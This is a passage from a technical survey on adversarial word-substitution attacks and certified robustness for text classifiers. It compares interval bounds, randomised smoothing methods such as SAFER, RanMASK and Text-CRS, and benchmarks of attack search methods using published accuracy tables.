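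A blend such as (0.8, 0.35), halfway between the first two vectors of word 1, does not correspond to a real word, and neither does the corner of the box. ASCC therefore penalises the entropy of the weights, a measure of how evenly they are spread. With three substitutes, entropy is 1.10 when the weights are equal and 0 when one word has all the weight, so the penalty pushes the blend towards a real word. The classifier then trains on these blends.

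The search cannot prove that the classifier is robust, because it may miss a blend that changes the label. Nor does finding such a blend usually prove the classifier vulnerable, since most blends are not sentences. The search gives ASCC a good supply of difficult training examples, but the robustness of the resulting classifier has to be measured by other means. Dong and colleagues used the genetic attack and PWWS on 1,000 IMDB reviews. The certified figures in the table are from Jia and colleagues.

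| Network and training | Unaltered | Genetic attack | PWWS | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, interval bound | 81.0% | 75.0% | 69.5% | 74.2% |
| Convolutional, ASCC | 81.7% | 78.2% | 76.2% | None |
| Recurrent, interval bound | 76.8% | 64.7% | 59.6% | 63.0% |
| Recurrent, ASCC | 82.5% | 79.0% | 77.1% | None |

The interval-trained networks' accuracy under PWWS is below their certified accuracy because PWWS could use words that the certificate did not cover. A language-model filter limited the words allowed in the genetic attack and the certificate, but it was not applied to PWWS.

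ASCC did better against both attacks, and its advantage was especially large for the recurrent network, where interval bounds have the most steps in which to widen. But the convolutional ASCC network has no certificate, so its robust accuracy could be anywhere up to 78.2%, while that of the interval-trained convolutional network is at least 74.2%.

The standard entropy penalty raised the convolutional network's accuracy from 75.1% to 78.2% under the genetic attack and from 61.6% to 75.7% under PWWS. The word vectors from ASCC training were also useful by themselves. A recurrent network with standard training had 73.4% accuracy under the genetic attack when it used these vectors, compared with 7.9% with GloVe.

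Because the method needs only gradients, it also works for large networks. Dong and colleagues raised BERT's accuracy under the genetic attack from 16.4% to 70.2%, but its accuracy on unaltered reviews fell from 92.2% to 77.5%.

### How far intervals reach for transformers

The rules for products and softmax are enough to compute interval limits for a transformer such as BERT, but the limits become too wide to be useful. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, measured this on small transformers with standard training. They calculated how far a single word's vector could move, in any direction, before a method could no longer guarantee the label. For comparison, they searched the whole vocabulary for the nearest word that changed the label. The table gives average distances for Yelp reviews.

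| Layers | Guaranteed by intervals | Guaranteed by linear limits | Nearest word that changes the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00031 | 0.483 | 1.005 |
| 2 | 0.00000022 | 0.149 | 1.103 |
| 3 | 0.00000000071 | 0.072 | 1.090 |

The second layer shrank the interval guarantee about 1,400-fold and the third another 300-fold, while the distance to the nearest harmful word hardly changed. These averages come from only ten reviews, but the differences are too large for the small sample to matter. Training on the bound could narrow the gap between the guarantee and that distance, as it did for smaller networks. An interval-trained SNLI classifier with attention between the premise and the hypothesis had a certified accuracy of 72.4%, so the method can work with attention. It fails when many attention layers are stacked, because each layer multiplies ranges that are already too wide.

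The linear limits in the table keep track of where each number came from. Instead of two constants, every number in the network has a lower and an upper limit that are linear functions of the word vectors. In the earlier case of ten times one number minus ten times another, the two functions cancel whenever the numbers are equal, and the false range of −4 to 4 disappears. Products need an extra step. If x is at least ℓₓ and y is at least ℓ_y, then (x − ℓₓ)(y − ℓ_y) cannot be negative, and multiplying out gives

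xy ≥ ℓ_y · x + ℓₓ · y − ℓₓℓ_y.

The right-hand side is linear in x and y, so it can serve as a lower bound for the product. The upper bound works the same way.

Xu, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond*, wrote software that automatically derives linear limits for almost any network, including transformers, and can train a network on them. It also handles synonym substitution directly. A linear limit has a separate term for each word, so the software can find the worst real substitute at each position without using the corners of a box. In the two-word example, this would give the exact minimum of 0.1. Xu and colleagues note that plain intervals are easy to extend to new architectures but can be loose enough to make training unstable.

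Linear limits also weaken with depth, as the table shows, and Shi and colleagues left out BERT because they considered it too hard to verify tightly. In 2022, *Are Transformers More Robust?* named only two earlier lines of work on verifying transformers, both on sentiment classification. *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (2023) derives tighter limits for the softmax step and tests them on a transformer trained on SST-2. It uses existing limits for the products in attention and leaves better ones to future work. The same year, Wang and colleagues listed BERT as a limitation of their method because interval limits on attention layers are too loose. The certificates they cite for BERT come from randomised smoothing, which needs no limits on the numbers inside the network.

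## Certificates from random word changes

Randomised smoothing needs only the classifier's predictions, so it avoids the interval bounds that become too wide in networks such as BERT. The defender makes many copies of a sentence, alters each one at random, runs the classifier on them all and outputs the label with the most votes. Changing the original sentence changes the copies only to a limited extent, so a label with a clear majority stays the same.

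The proof depends only on how the defender makes the copies and on the vote counts, so the same proof covers a small convolutional network and BERT. It also works for models that take letters or pieces of words as input, which have no single vector per word to draw a box around. The vote defines a new classifier, called the smoothed classifier, built on the original, called the base classifier.

### Random synonym copies

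SAFER, the method of Ye and colleagues, replaces every word in a copy of the text with a random member of that word's sampling set. The defender uses this set, which differs from the substitution set that limits the attacker. Ye and colleagues treat two words as synonyms if their counter-fitted vectors have a cosine similarity of at least 0.8, and they group each word with all the words reachable from it through chains of synonyms. A word's sampling set is the K group members most similar to that word (K = 100 by default), or the whole group if it has fewer than K members.

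Suppose the attacker replaces "tired" with "worn", and 90 of the 100 words in the sampling set for "tired" are also in the set for "worn". The overlap is then 0.90. If the two words belong to a group of only 40 words, they have the same sampling set and the overlap is 1. The attacker gains nothing from this replacement because it doesn't change the probability of any random copy.

The defender draws each word of a copy independently, so the overlaps multiply. If the attacker may change R words, the share of copies that the change can affect is at most

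q = 1 − o₁ · o₂ · … · o_R,

where o₁ to o_R are the R smallest overlaps in the sentence, each taken for the word's least favourable substitute. Both versions of the sentence produce every shared copy with the same probability, so the votes of these copies stay the same. In the worst case, all the affected copies voted for the correct label and their replacements all vote for its closest rival. Each lost vote then counts twice, and the certificate requires

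(share of votes for the correct label) − (share for the closest rival) > 2q.

Ye and colleagues prove that this bound is the best possible given only the two vote shares, because for any such pair some base classifier performs as badly as the bound allows.

### A certificate from 5,000 copies

The correct label for the earlier 20-word review about thin plot and tired jokes is "negative", and the attacker may change every word. Suppose the overlap is 0.95 for "thin", 0.90 for "tired", 0.96 for "warm" and 1 for all other words. The product is 0.821, so q is 0.179 and the lead must exceed 0.358.

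The defender cannot run the classifier on every possible copy, so the vote shares are estimates from a random sample. Ye and colleagues use 5,000 copies per text and a significance level of 1%. To allow for sampling error, they subtract

2 · √((ln(1/0.01) + ln(number of labels)) / (2 · 5,000))

from the lead, which comes to 0.046 with two labels. If 4,300 of the 5,000 copies vote "negative", the lead is 0.86 − 0.14 = 0.72. This leaves 0.72 − 0.358 − 0.046 = 0.316, which is above zero, so the defender can certify the review. With these overlaps, 3,512 votes would have been enough.

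The guarantee is statistical, because the test has a probability of at most 1% of certifying a sentence that does not meet the condition. Among 1,000 such sentences, up to ten false certificates would be unsurprising. Lowering the error probability from 1% to 0.01% with the same 5,000 copies raises the allowance only from 0.046 to 0.063.

The guarantee also covers only the smoothed classifier. In the experiments of Ye and colleagues, TextFooler reduced the accuracy of an ordinary BERT on IMDB from 91% to 20.1%. The smoothed version had a certified accuracy of 87.35%, even with every word open to change. A company that certified the smoothed version but then ran BERT only once per review would still be using the vulnerable model. Ye and colleagues infer that the smoothed version's accuracy under TextFooler must be at least 87.35%, but this follows only if the attack uses the certified substitution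 sets. The original TextFooler accepts words with a similarity as low as 0.7, below the 0.8 minimum for those sets.

### Why the sampling sets must be large, but not too large

The correct label's lead is at most 1, so q must be below one half, and the overlaps must multiply to more than one half. If every changeable word had an overlap of 0.99, the product would fall below one half after 69 words. When an attacker may change every word, SAFER can certify a long review only if most of its words have an overlap of 1 or no synonyms.

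A larger K helps because more groups fit entirely inside their sampling sets. But it also puts less similar words into the copies, which makes them harder to classify. The table shows this for a convolutional network on 1,250 IMDB reviews.

| K | Accuracy on unaltered reviews | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88.47% | 65.58% |
| 50 | 88.48% | 77.32% |
| 100 | 88.09% | 81.16% |
| 250 | 84.83% | 79.98% |
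| 1,000 | 67.54% | 65.13% |

At K = 1,000, nearly all of the smoothed classifier's correct predictions are certified, but it misclassifies almost a third of the reviews. Ye and colleagues train the base classifier on randomly altered sentences, because it classifies only such sentences in the vote. For BERT, they train only the top layer this way.

With the same kind of convolutional network and the same synonym sets, interval training reached 79.74%. SAFER's 1.4-point lead is about 18 of 1,250 reviews and could be chance. SAFER's 87.35% with BERT matters more, because interval bounds can't certify BERT. On Amazon reviews with five possible labels, SAFER certified only 24.92%, compared with 14.00% for interval training.

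### Masking words instead of replacing them

SAFER requires the defender to know the attacker's synonym list. Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, remove this requirement with a method called RanMASK. It hides a fixed share of randomly chosen words in each copy, much as BERT's pre-training does. A copy that hides every changed word is the same whether it comes from the original or the attacked text, so it doesn't matter whether the attacker wrote a synonym, an unrelated word or a misspelling.

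If a text has h words, each copy keeps k of them visible and the attacker changes d, the share of copies that show at least one changed word is

Δ = 1 − C(h − d, k) / C(h, k),

where C(h, k) is the number of ways to choose k words out of h. The certificate requires

p − β · Δ > 0.5,

where p is a lower confidence limit on the correct label's share of the vote. The factor β is the share of votes that the correct label gets, on the original text, among the copies that show a position the attacker changes. Only these votes are at risk, and setting β to 1 is always safe.

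A 43-word news item with 90% masking has four visible words per copy. If the attacker changes five words, 59.8% of the copies show none of them, so Δ is 0.402. With β = 1, the correct label needs 90.2% of the vote. Six changes would require 96.5%. No vote share can certify seven changes, because fewer than half the copies would show none of the changed words.

Zeng and colleagues report certifying more than half of the texts in AG News, a collection of short news items, against any change of five words, and more than half of those in SST-2 against any change of two. *MaskPure* (2024) lists RanMASK's results on AG News at several masking rates. The last column of the table gives the largest number of changes that any vote could cover for a 43-word item, calculated from the condition above.

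| Words masked | Accuracy on unaltered texts | Reported median number of certified changes | Most that the condition allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 96.2% | 1 | 0 |
| 50% | 95.7% | 1 | 0 |
| 60% | 95.7% | 2 | 1 |
| 70% | 94.5% | 2 | 1 |
| 80% | 92.0% | 3 | 2 |
| 90% | 91.1% | 5 | 6 |

The first five reported medians are one higher than the condition allows. With 40% masking, for example, a changed word is visible in 60% of the copies, and an attacker who could change all of those votes would win. The published figures may count the smallest number of changes without a guarantee, in which case the median of five in the last row should perhaps be four. Another possible cause is the estimate of β, which Zeng and colleagues obtain by sampling and *MaskPure* approximates by the vote share p. The true value depends on which words the attacker picks, and a 43-word text has 962,598 possible sets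 of five words. An estimate that is too low for the worst set would produce certificates that don't hold.

RanMASK certifies predictions against replacing a few words with any others, whereas SAFER can allow every word to change, but only to a listed synonym. RanMASK's certificates therefore also cover changes that should flip the label, such as replacing "good" with "terrible". If the sentiment of a short film review depends on one word, a certificate for two arbitrary changes means that the smoothed classifier would keep its label even if changing that word reversed the writer's opinion.

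*RobustMask* (2025) uses masking to certify models that rank documents rather than classify them. In this setting, an attacker alters a text to change its place in the ranking.

### Reordering, inserting and deleting words

*Text-CRS* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2023) extends smoothing to attacks that also move, add or remove words. The method adds noise to the word vectors and their positions, with a different kind of noise for each operation. The certificate includes a radius, which measures how large a change the vote can withstand.

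For substitution, Text-CRS draws close synonyms more often than distant ones. The probability falls in steps with a synonym's rank in the list, so a copy is more likely to replace "good" with "excellent" than with "admirable". The radius limits the sum of the ranks of all the attacker's substitutes. With p as the correct label's share and r as the closest rival's, it is the larger of

ln(p/r) / (2ε) and −ln(1 − p + r) / ε,

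where ε is 5 divided by the size of the synonym list. With 50 synonyms and a vote of 99% to 1%, the radius is 39. This covers replacing 39 words with their nearest synonym, or nine words with their fourth nearest. Even if all 100,000 sampled copies agreed, the radius at 99.9% confidence would be only 88.9. IMDB reviews average 215 words in these experiments, so a certificate with a list of 50 cannot cover changes to every word of a typical review, as SAFER's can. A list of 250 raises the maximum to 444 but makes the copies noisier.

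The proof treats a word's synonyms as evenly spaced points on a line, so that a substitution shifts the noise along that line. But a substitute has its own synonym list, which may not be a shifted version of the original word's list. The guarantee for real synonym lists therefore depends on an assumption that SAFER's overlap calculation does not require.

To certify against reordering, Text-CRS shuffles words within random groups. The radius limits the total number of positions that words move, so swapping two neighbours counts as two. When a single group covers the whole text, the formula is more cautious than necessary, because complete shuffling gives every ordering of the text the same distribution of copies, so no reordering can change the vote.

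Insertion combines a complete shuffle with Gaussian noise, random numbers from a bell curve, added to every word vector. The radius is

(σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(r)),

where σ is the strength of the noise and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. It limits the distance between the inserted words' vectors and the vectors they displace, so it does not correspond to a fixed number of insertions. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a radius of 2 for BERT covers about 53% of random insertions from among a word's five closest neighbours, but only 11% from among the closest 50. An unrelated word is likely to fall outside it.

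For deletion, the method completely shuffles the copies and removes each word with a fixed probability. The radius is the number of words an attacker may remove. The insertion certificate can also cover the other three operations, usually with lower accuracy, because every operation changes vectors or positions.

The next table gives results for BERT on IMDB, using the noise level that gave the highest certified accuracy for each operation. Ordinary BERT classified 91.5% of unaltered reviews correctly.

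| Operation | Noise | Unaltered | Certified | Certified on attacked reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution | List of 50 synonyms | 91.5% | 89.6% | 84.4% (TextFooler) |
| Reordering | Shuffling within groups of half the text | 91.9% | 92.4% | 83.0% (random reordering) |
| Insertion | Complete shuffle and Gaussian noise of 0.5 | 91.9% | 90.8% | 86.2% (synonyms), 80.6% (BAE) |
| Deletion | Complete shuffle and 30% of words removed | 92.5% | 91.4% | 82.8% (removal of unimportant words) |

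One certified figure exceeds the accuracy on unaltered reviews because Zhang and colleagues measured certified accuracy on only 500 reviews. They do not state how many words an attacker may change for the certified figures. Certified accuracy falls as the radius grows, and these figures are close to the accuracy on unaltered reviews, so they probably include every review with a certificate of any size. The figures are not comparable with the 87.35% that Ye and colleagues obtained with every word open to change.

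The last column gives the smoothed classifier's results on 500 reviews per attack that had already fooled an ordinary model. The attacks never queried the smoothed classifier, so this is a transfer test, and a direct attack might succeed more often. TextFooler reduced the ordinary BERT's accuracy to 21.8%, and reordering reduced it to 7.5%.

Zhang and colleagues also report that Text-CRS's certified accuracy under attack was 64 points higher than SAFER's, averaged over five attacks. SAFER has no certificate for four of them, so it scores zero on each. On TextFooler, the only substitution attack, Text-CRS averaged 88.0% and SAFER 86.5%. This advantage on word substitution is small, so Text-CRS is useful mainly because it covers more operations.

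### What the copies cost

Every copy takes one forward pass, a run of the base classifier from input to output. SAFER's certificates take 5,000 passes per text. Text-CRS uses 100 copies to find the most likely label and another 100,000 to estimate that label's share of the vote.

| Method | Passes per text | Confidence per text | Passes for 1,000 texts | Time at 1,000 passes per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
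| SAFER | 5,000 | 99% | 5 million | 1 hour 23 minutes |
| Text-CRS | 100,100 | 99.9% | 100.1 million | 27 hours 48 minutes |

TextFooler needed an average of 1,134 queries to attack an IMDB review. Certifying a review takes over four times as many runs with SAFER and 88 times as many with Text-CRS. Interval bounds are much faster where they work, and Jia and colleagues computed them for 1,000 reviews in five seconds.

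The number of copies needed depends on how close the label's share of the vote is to the share it needs. In the RanMASK example with five changes, the label needs 90.2% of the vote. If every copy agrees, 67 copies are enough to establish this at 99.9% confidence. If the true share is 93%, it takes about 800. Short texts may not need sampling. A 20-word review with four visible words has only 4,845 different masked copies, fewer than SAFER's sample, and classifying all of them gives the exact vote. With β set to 1, the certificate is then certain instead of statistical.

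Smoothing also makes everyday use take more computation, because each prediction is a vote over many copies of the text. In the SAFER example, the certificate implies that the classifier would label at least 65.8% of the copies of any attacked version "negative". A vote over about 100 copies would then give the right answer more than 99.9% of the time, but would take about 100 times as much computation as an ordinary prediction. The same methods could in principle certify a classifier built on a large language model, since they need only its labels, but each copy would then require running a much larger model.

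### Certificates without random copies

DeepT (Bonaert et al., 2021) returns to bounding the numbers inside a transformer, but it also tracks relationships between them that intervals lose. It does this with zonotopes, which express each number as a centre plus multiples of shared unknowns that lie between −1 and 1. In the earlier example, the two substitutes had the vectors (0.3, 0.3) and (0.7, 0.7). A zonotope represents both entries as 0.5 + 0.2e, with the same unknown e, so ten times the first minus ten times the second is exactly zero. Intervals gave a range from −4 to 4.

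Multiplication brings back some of the slack. The product of the two entries is 0.25 + 0.2e + 0.04e², and a zonotope can't include an e² term. Since e² lies between 0 and 1, the method replaces 0.04e² with 0.02 + 0.02f, where f is a new independent unknown. The lower limit becomes 0.05, although the true minimum is 0.09. Attention multiplies many such numbers in every layer, so the errors build up. The certificate holds with certainty and applies to the original network, but Zhang and colleagues judge that few methods of this kind can give tight results for large pretrained models such as BERT.

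*TextVerifier* (Sun and Ruan, 2023) also certifies the original classifier and needs only its outputs. It looks for the smallest number of word changes that flips the label by testing every single substitution, then every pair, then every triple. If no single change or pair flips the label, the smallest number is at least three, which is a lower limit. A separate search looks for any adversarial sentence and restores as many original words as it can while the label stays flipped. The number of words still changed is an upper limit. The user can stop at any time and keep both limits.

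For the 20-word review with ten changeable words and eight substitutes each, there are 80 single changes, 2,880 pairs and 61,440 triples. Testing them all takes 64,400 runs, fewer than one Text-CRS certificate takes, and proves whether any change of up to three words alters the prediction. The numbers grow quickly with length. A review with 50 changeable words and 14 substitutes each has 240,100 pairs and nearly 54 million triples. Sun and Ruan therefore limited the length of the texts and the number of substitutes in their experiments.

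On one Yelp review, the limits for a convolutional network were one and nine after the search tested single changes, and met at three after it tested triples. BERT classified almost 900 of 1,000 test texts correctly, and for more than 850 of these the limits met by the time the search had covered all pairs. The limits meet when the search finds a wrong label, so one or two substitutions were enough to make BERT misclassify most of these texts.

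The upper limits were also lower than those from existing attacks. On one-sentence film reviews, Sun and Ruan's search changed an average of 1.57 words to fool BERT, compared with 2.23 for BERT-Attack, 3.15 for TextFooler and 3.39 for particle-swarm search. Each average covers only the sentences on which that attack succeeded, so part of the difference may come from the attacks succeeding on different sentences.

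## Comparing attacks and defences on equal terms

An attack's score depends on its search method, substitution sets, filters, number of queries and victim model, and papers that introduce a new search often change several of the others too. Jin and colleagues, for instance, compared TextFooler with the genetic attack even though TextFooler filters candidates by sentence similarity and the genetic attack uses a language model. If one attack does better, its filter may be less strict. Defence scores are also hard to compare, because papers have usually tested each defence against a different selection of attacks under different rules.

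### Search methods with the same substitutes

In *Searching for a Search Method*, Yoo and colleagues ran the search methods of several earlier attacks in three fixed settings, which took substitutes from counter-fitted neighbours, HowNet and WordNet respectively. Every setting required substitutes to have the same part of speech as the original word, left stop words unchanged, allowed each word to change only once and required a sentence similarity of at least 0.9. The counter-fitted setting also required a similarity of at least 0.9 between the vectors of the original word and its substitute. No setting limited the number of queries or the share of words changed.

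Yoo and colleagues attacked BERT and an LSTM on 1,000 Yelp reviews and 500 one-sentence film reviews, and BERT alone on 1,000 SNLI pairs. This gives 15 combinations of model, dataset and setting.

TextFooler and PWWS decide in advance the order in which they try to replace words. The benchmark also includes full greedy search, which tests every allowed replacement at every step and makes the best one. Beam search does the same for the eight best sentences so far. As a control, one search tries to replace the words in random order. The table shows success rates against BERT on Yelp, with the average number of queries per successful attack in brackets.

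| Search | Counter-fitted | HowNet | WordNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 29.9% (61) | 72.3% (279) | 53.9% (118) |
| Ranking by deletion, as in TextFooler | 33.7% (189) | 91.9% (364) | 54.3% (238) |
| Ranking as in PWWS | 35.3% (259) | 95.1% (1,300) | 58.2% (395) |
| Full greedy | 39.5% (810) | 93.2% (3,668) | 63.2% (1,480) |
| Beam search, width 8 | 42.7% (5,546) | 95.6% (19,810) | 67.3% (9,674) |
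| Genetic | 37.6% (5,098) | 89.3% (11,015) | 62.1% (8,257) |
| Particle swarm | 47.2% (20,279) | 96.6% (62,346) | 74.9% (28,971) |

Moving from counter-fitted neighbours to HowNet raised the success rate of full greedy search by 53.7 points. Replacing random order with the particle swarm raised the success rate by 17 to 24 points, depending on the setting. Random order with HowNet beat the swarm with counter-fitted neighbours by 25 points, so comparing only those two scores would make random order look like the much better search method. The settings also differ in their filters, so the 53.7-point gap reflects the combined effect of the filters and the word lists.

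These results also limit what we can conclude from Zang and colleagues' experiments, in which the swarm beat PWWS's greedy search by 18.2 points on IMDB with HowNet substitutes. On Yelp, also with HowNet substitutes, it led by 1.5 points. Zang and colleagues used reviews of at most 100 words and discarded attacks that changed more than a quarter of the words. A greedy search has more chances to succeed with longer reviews and no such limit on changes, which probably explains much of the difference.

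On short texts, the choice of search hardly mattered when there were few substitutes. With counter-fitted neighbours on SNLI, random-order search succeeded on 18.3% of pairs with an average of five queries, while swarm search succeeded on 20.1% with an average of 1,248. Over all 15 combinations, swarm search's success rate was 1.2 points higher than beam search's. Almost all of this lead came from Yelp, where it averaged 2.8 points, compared with 0.1 on the two datasets of short texts.

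The genetic search did worse than beam search. It used more queries in 11 of the 15 combinations and had a higher success rate in only one. Against BERT on Yelp, it did not even match full greedy search. One possible reason is that it makes about one new change per generation and stops after 20, which may be too few for a long review.

Full greedy search came within 2.1 points of beam search on average. If useful replacements often worked only in combination, beam search should have gained more from keeping eight candidate sentences instead of one. Yoo and colleagues suggest that attacks on transformers may be approximately submodular, so that later replacements usually add less than earlier ones. The evidence is indirect, since beam search can also miss an adversarial sentence.

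### What a higher success rate costs

Search methods differ greatly in how fast their query counts grow with text length. For a 20-word review with ten content words and eight substitutes for each, ranking the words by deletion takes 21 queries, and trying every substitute once takes another 80. Full greedy search tests 80 replacements at the first step, 72 at the second and so on, up to 440 in total. Beam search with a width of eight can take 2,960. For a review twice as long, the ranked search needs about twice as many queries and full greedy search nearly four times as many.

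An attacker with a small query budget is better off ranking the words first. When Yoo and colleagues set limits of up to 20,000 queries per Yelp review, the ranked searches led at low limits, but full greedy and beam search overtook them at higher ones. The genetic and swarm searches lagged behind. But on SNLI, ranking the words first often wasted queries because the sentences are so short.

White-box access did little to improve the word ranking. Ranking words by gradient size avoids the queries that deletion needs, but deleting or hiding words worked at least as well in 12 of the 15 combinations. With HowNet on Yelp, attacks on BERT succeeded on 77.6% of reviews when words were ranked by gradient, compared with 91.9% when they were ranked by deletion.

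The query counts for the swarm attack come from TextAttack's implementation, whose mutation step needs far more queries than the random mutation that Zang and colleagues describe. The benchmark shows that this implementation needs many queries, but the published algorithm may not.

Success rates also don't measure how much of the text an attack changes. On Yelp reviews that every search attacked successfully with HowNet substitutes, beam search changed 2.4% of the words and the swarm changed 6.1%. In a 136-word review, that is about three words and eight words respectively. A limit on the share of words changed would therefore rule out more of the swarm's successes than of beam search's.

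Zhan, Zheng and colleagues (2022) measured running time as well as query counts in *PARSE*. They attacked 500 texts per dataset on the same machine and averaged five runs. The table shows their results for a convolutional network on Yelp with HowNet substitutes.

| Search | Success rate | Queries per review | Hours for 500 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 83.0% | 252 | 1.0 |
| Ranking by hiding words | 91.8% | 221 | 0.4 |
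| PARSE, width 8 | 96.8% | 1,065 | 1.6 |
| Full greedy | 96.4% | 3,327 | 7.6 |
| Genetic | 97.1% | 13,469 | 37.9 |
| Beam search, width 8 | 97.8% | 18,327 | 58.7 |
| Particle swarm | 98.5% | 51,341 | 111.8 |

The swarm took about 300 times as long as the ranked search to gain 6.7 points. With substitutes from GloVe vectors, it completed only 168 of 500 Yelp reviews in a week against the convolutional network and 224 against an LSTM.

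Zhan and colleagues' own method, PARSE, addresses a weakness in word rankings. When they deleted the least important word from a Yelp review, about 72% of the words changed rank, compared with about 46% for one-sentence film reviews. PARSE therefore groups neighbouring words in the ranking if their ranks are unstable, and replaces them together. According to the published formula, it chooses the best combination within a group, but groups on Yelp average about ten words for this network. Even with two substitutes per word, a group of ten has 59,049 combinations, so with an average of 1,065 queries the program must be testing only a small share of them.

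Query counts leave out some of the computation an attack requires. In another of their tests on 500 film reviews, TextBugger, which alters letters as well as words, averaged 48 queries and took 29 seconds in total, while BAE averaged 56 queries and took 627 seconds. BAE gets its substitutes from a language model, and running that model does not count as a query.

The two benchmarks give different results on some points, even though each holds its substitutes fixed. On film reviews, Zhan and colleagues found that the genetic search beat the swarm by three to five points against both the LSTM and the convolutional network, while Yoo and colleagues found the two within a point of each other against the LSTM. The difference is much larger for the substitutes that both groups call GloVe. Full greedy search against an LSTM on Yelp succeeded on 53.0% of reviews in Yoo and colleagues' benchmark and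 98.9% in Zhan and colleagues'. Yoo and colleagues used counter-fitted vectors and a minimum word similarity of 0.9. Zhan and colleagues describe ordinary GloVe vectors, in which "cheaper" is a near neighbour of "expensive", and list only part-of-speech and sentence-similarity filters.

### What a toolkit fixes

TextAttack lets a user change the search method and keep the rest of the attack, which is how Yoo and colleagues ran every search in the same setting. It also gives different research groups the same code. But a packaged attack does not fix every condition of a test. The one for swarm search sets no minimum sentence similarity and no query limit. Its scores are not comparable with the HowNet column in the first table, which comes from the same toolkit and lexicon but includes a strict similarity filter.

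The user also chooses the victim model and the test sentences. OpenAttack labels attacks by how much access they need, but two score-based attacks can still differ several hundredfold in how many queries they make, as random order and the swarm did on Yelp.

### Two defences that use the attacker's synonyms

Before these benchmarks, papers mostly compared defences on substitution sets that the defender knew in advance. Defences compared this way include the synonym encoding method (SEM) and adversarial training with fast gradient projection (ATFL).

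*Natural Language Adversarial Defense through Synonym Encoding* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced SEM, which replaces each word with a code before the text enters the network. SEM goes through the vocabulary from the most frequent word to the least and, for each word without a code, looks up the ten nearest counter-fitted neighbours within a fixed distance. If any of these neighbours already has a code, the word takes the code of the closest one that does. Otherwise the word becomes its own code. Any neighbours still without a code then get the same code as the word. The network trains on the encoded text and needs no other change.

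If every word shares a code with all its allowed substitutes, the network receives the same input whichever one the attacker picks, so running it once proves that the prediction is robust. But giving one code to all words linked by a chain of neighbours would merge words such as "good" and "terrible". SEM avoids some of this by putting each word in only one group, even if it has neighbours in two. Suppose "slim" is a neighbour of both "slight" and "weak", which have different codes, and gets the code of "slight". Replacing "slim" with "weak" then still changes the input, so an attack can succeed through such pairs.

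On IMDB, a convolutional network with SEM had 86.8% accuracy on unaltered reviews and between 66.4% and 71.8% under three attacks. An interval-trained network had 78.6% on unaltered reviews and between 71.5% and 72.5% under attack. SEM preserved more accuracy on unaltered reviews but was not more robust. It also worked with BERT, whose accuracy was 89.5% before the attacks and 89.3% under each of them. Undefended, BERT's accuracy fell to 40.7% or less under the same attacks. Wang, Jin and colleagues built every method's synonym sets from the same counter-fitted vectors, so SEM had already merged most of the words the attacks tried.

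ATFL is a form of adversarial training, in which a network learns from sentences altered to fool it. Alzantot and colleagues and Zang and colleagues had found that adding a batch of such sentences to the training data once and retraining did little to protect the networks they attacked. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Training with Fast Gradient Projection Method*, argue that the network needs many new altered sentences throughout training, made against its current weights. Most attacks are too slow to generate them.

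Their attack uses the same gradient estimate as HotFlip to find the best replacement at every position, choosing from counter-fitted neighbours of the original words. It makes the best of these replacements, then computes a new gradient. The attack took 8 seconds to produce 200 adversarial news items against a convolutional network. PWWS took 122 seconds, and an improved genetic attack that can change the same position more than once took 965. The gradient attack and PWWS both reduced accuracy to 37.5%, whereas gradient estimates had done much worse than PWWS in Ren and colleagues' IMDB experiment. The linear estimate is probably more reliable here because the attack uses close neighbours and recomputes the gradient after each step.

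During training, ATFL minimises

½ · (loss on the original) + ½ · (loss on the altered text) + ½ · (distance between the two outputs).

The last term, called logit pairing, penalises any change in the network's output, including changes too small to affect the label. Under the improved genetic attack, the convolutional network's accuracy on news items was 30.0% with normal training, 75.0% with adversarial training alone and 88.0% with logit pairing added. The table compares ATFL with other defences under this attack.

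| Network | Normal training | SEM | Interval training | ATFL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 30.0% | 80.0% | 86.0% | 88.0% |
| LSTM | 26.5% | 85.5% | 79.5% | 88.0% |
| Bidirectional LSTM | 25.5% | 87.5% | 79.0% | 87.5% |

These figures come from 200 news items, so the two-point gap between ATFL and interval training for the convolutional network amounts to four items. ATFL's lead over interval training was larger for the recurrent networks. Under the same attack on Yahoo! Answers questions with ten possible labels, an LSTM had 67.5% accuracy with ATFL and 31.5% with interval training. However, interval training allows a certificate, while ATFL's scores are only upper bounds on robust accuracy.

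The convolutional network with ATFL had 88.0% accuracy under all five attacks tested. It classified 178 of the 200 items correctly before the attacks, and each attack lowered that number by two. Its robust accuracy on these substitution sets may be close to 88%, but the attacks could also share a weakness, which only a certificate or an exhaustive test could rule out.

### Ranking defences under one set of limits

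Li, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Searching for an Effective Defender*, tested eleven defences against the same attacks. SEM and ATFL were not among them. All the defences used BERT, and each attack had to stay within four limits:

- a sentence similarity of at least 0.84
- at most 50 candidates per word
- at most 30% of words changed in news items from AG News and 10% in IMDB reviews
- at most 50 queries per word of text

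An average news item has 44 words, so an attacker could change up to 13 of them and make up to 2,200 queries. For an average IMDB review of 208 words, the limits are 20 changes and 10,400 queries.

The attacks were TextFooler, BERT-Attack and TextBugger, all of which rank words and then search greedily. In preliminary tests, the genetic and swarm attacks were slow and did poorly within the query limit. The limit hardly affects a ranked search. TextFooler averaged 317 queries against undefended BERT on news items, whereas the swarm attack averaged over 20,000 against BERT on Yelp in every setting. The benchmark therefore measures resistance to attacks that use few queries, and an attacker who can make more queries might reduce any of the scores further.

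Several of the defences shift word vectors during training instead of replacing words, so they need no synonym list. Projected gradient descent (PGD) moves the vectors a few steps in a direction that raises the loss, pulls them back if they go beyond a maximum distance, and trains the network on the result. FreeLB is a variant of this. FreeLB++, which Li, Xu and colleagues developed, removes the maximum distance. With t steps of length α, the vectors can then move by up to tα, so the number of steps determines how far they can go.

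The table shows accuracy under attack on 1,000 texts from each dataset.

| Defence | What it trains on or averages | AG News, TextFooler | AG News, BERT-Attack | IMDB, TextFooler | IMDB, BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary training | 19.1% | 27.2% | 10.3% | 5.8% |
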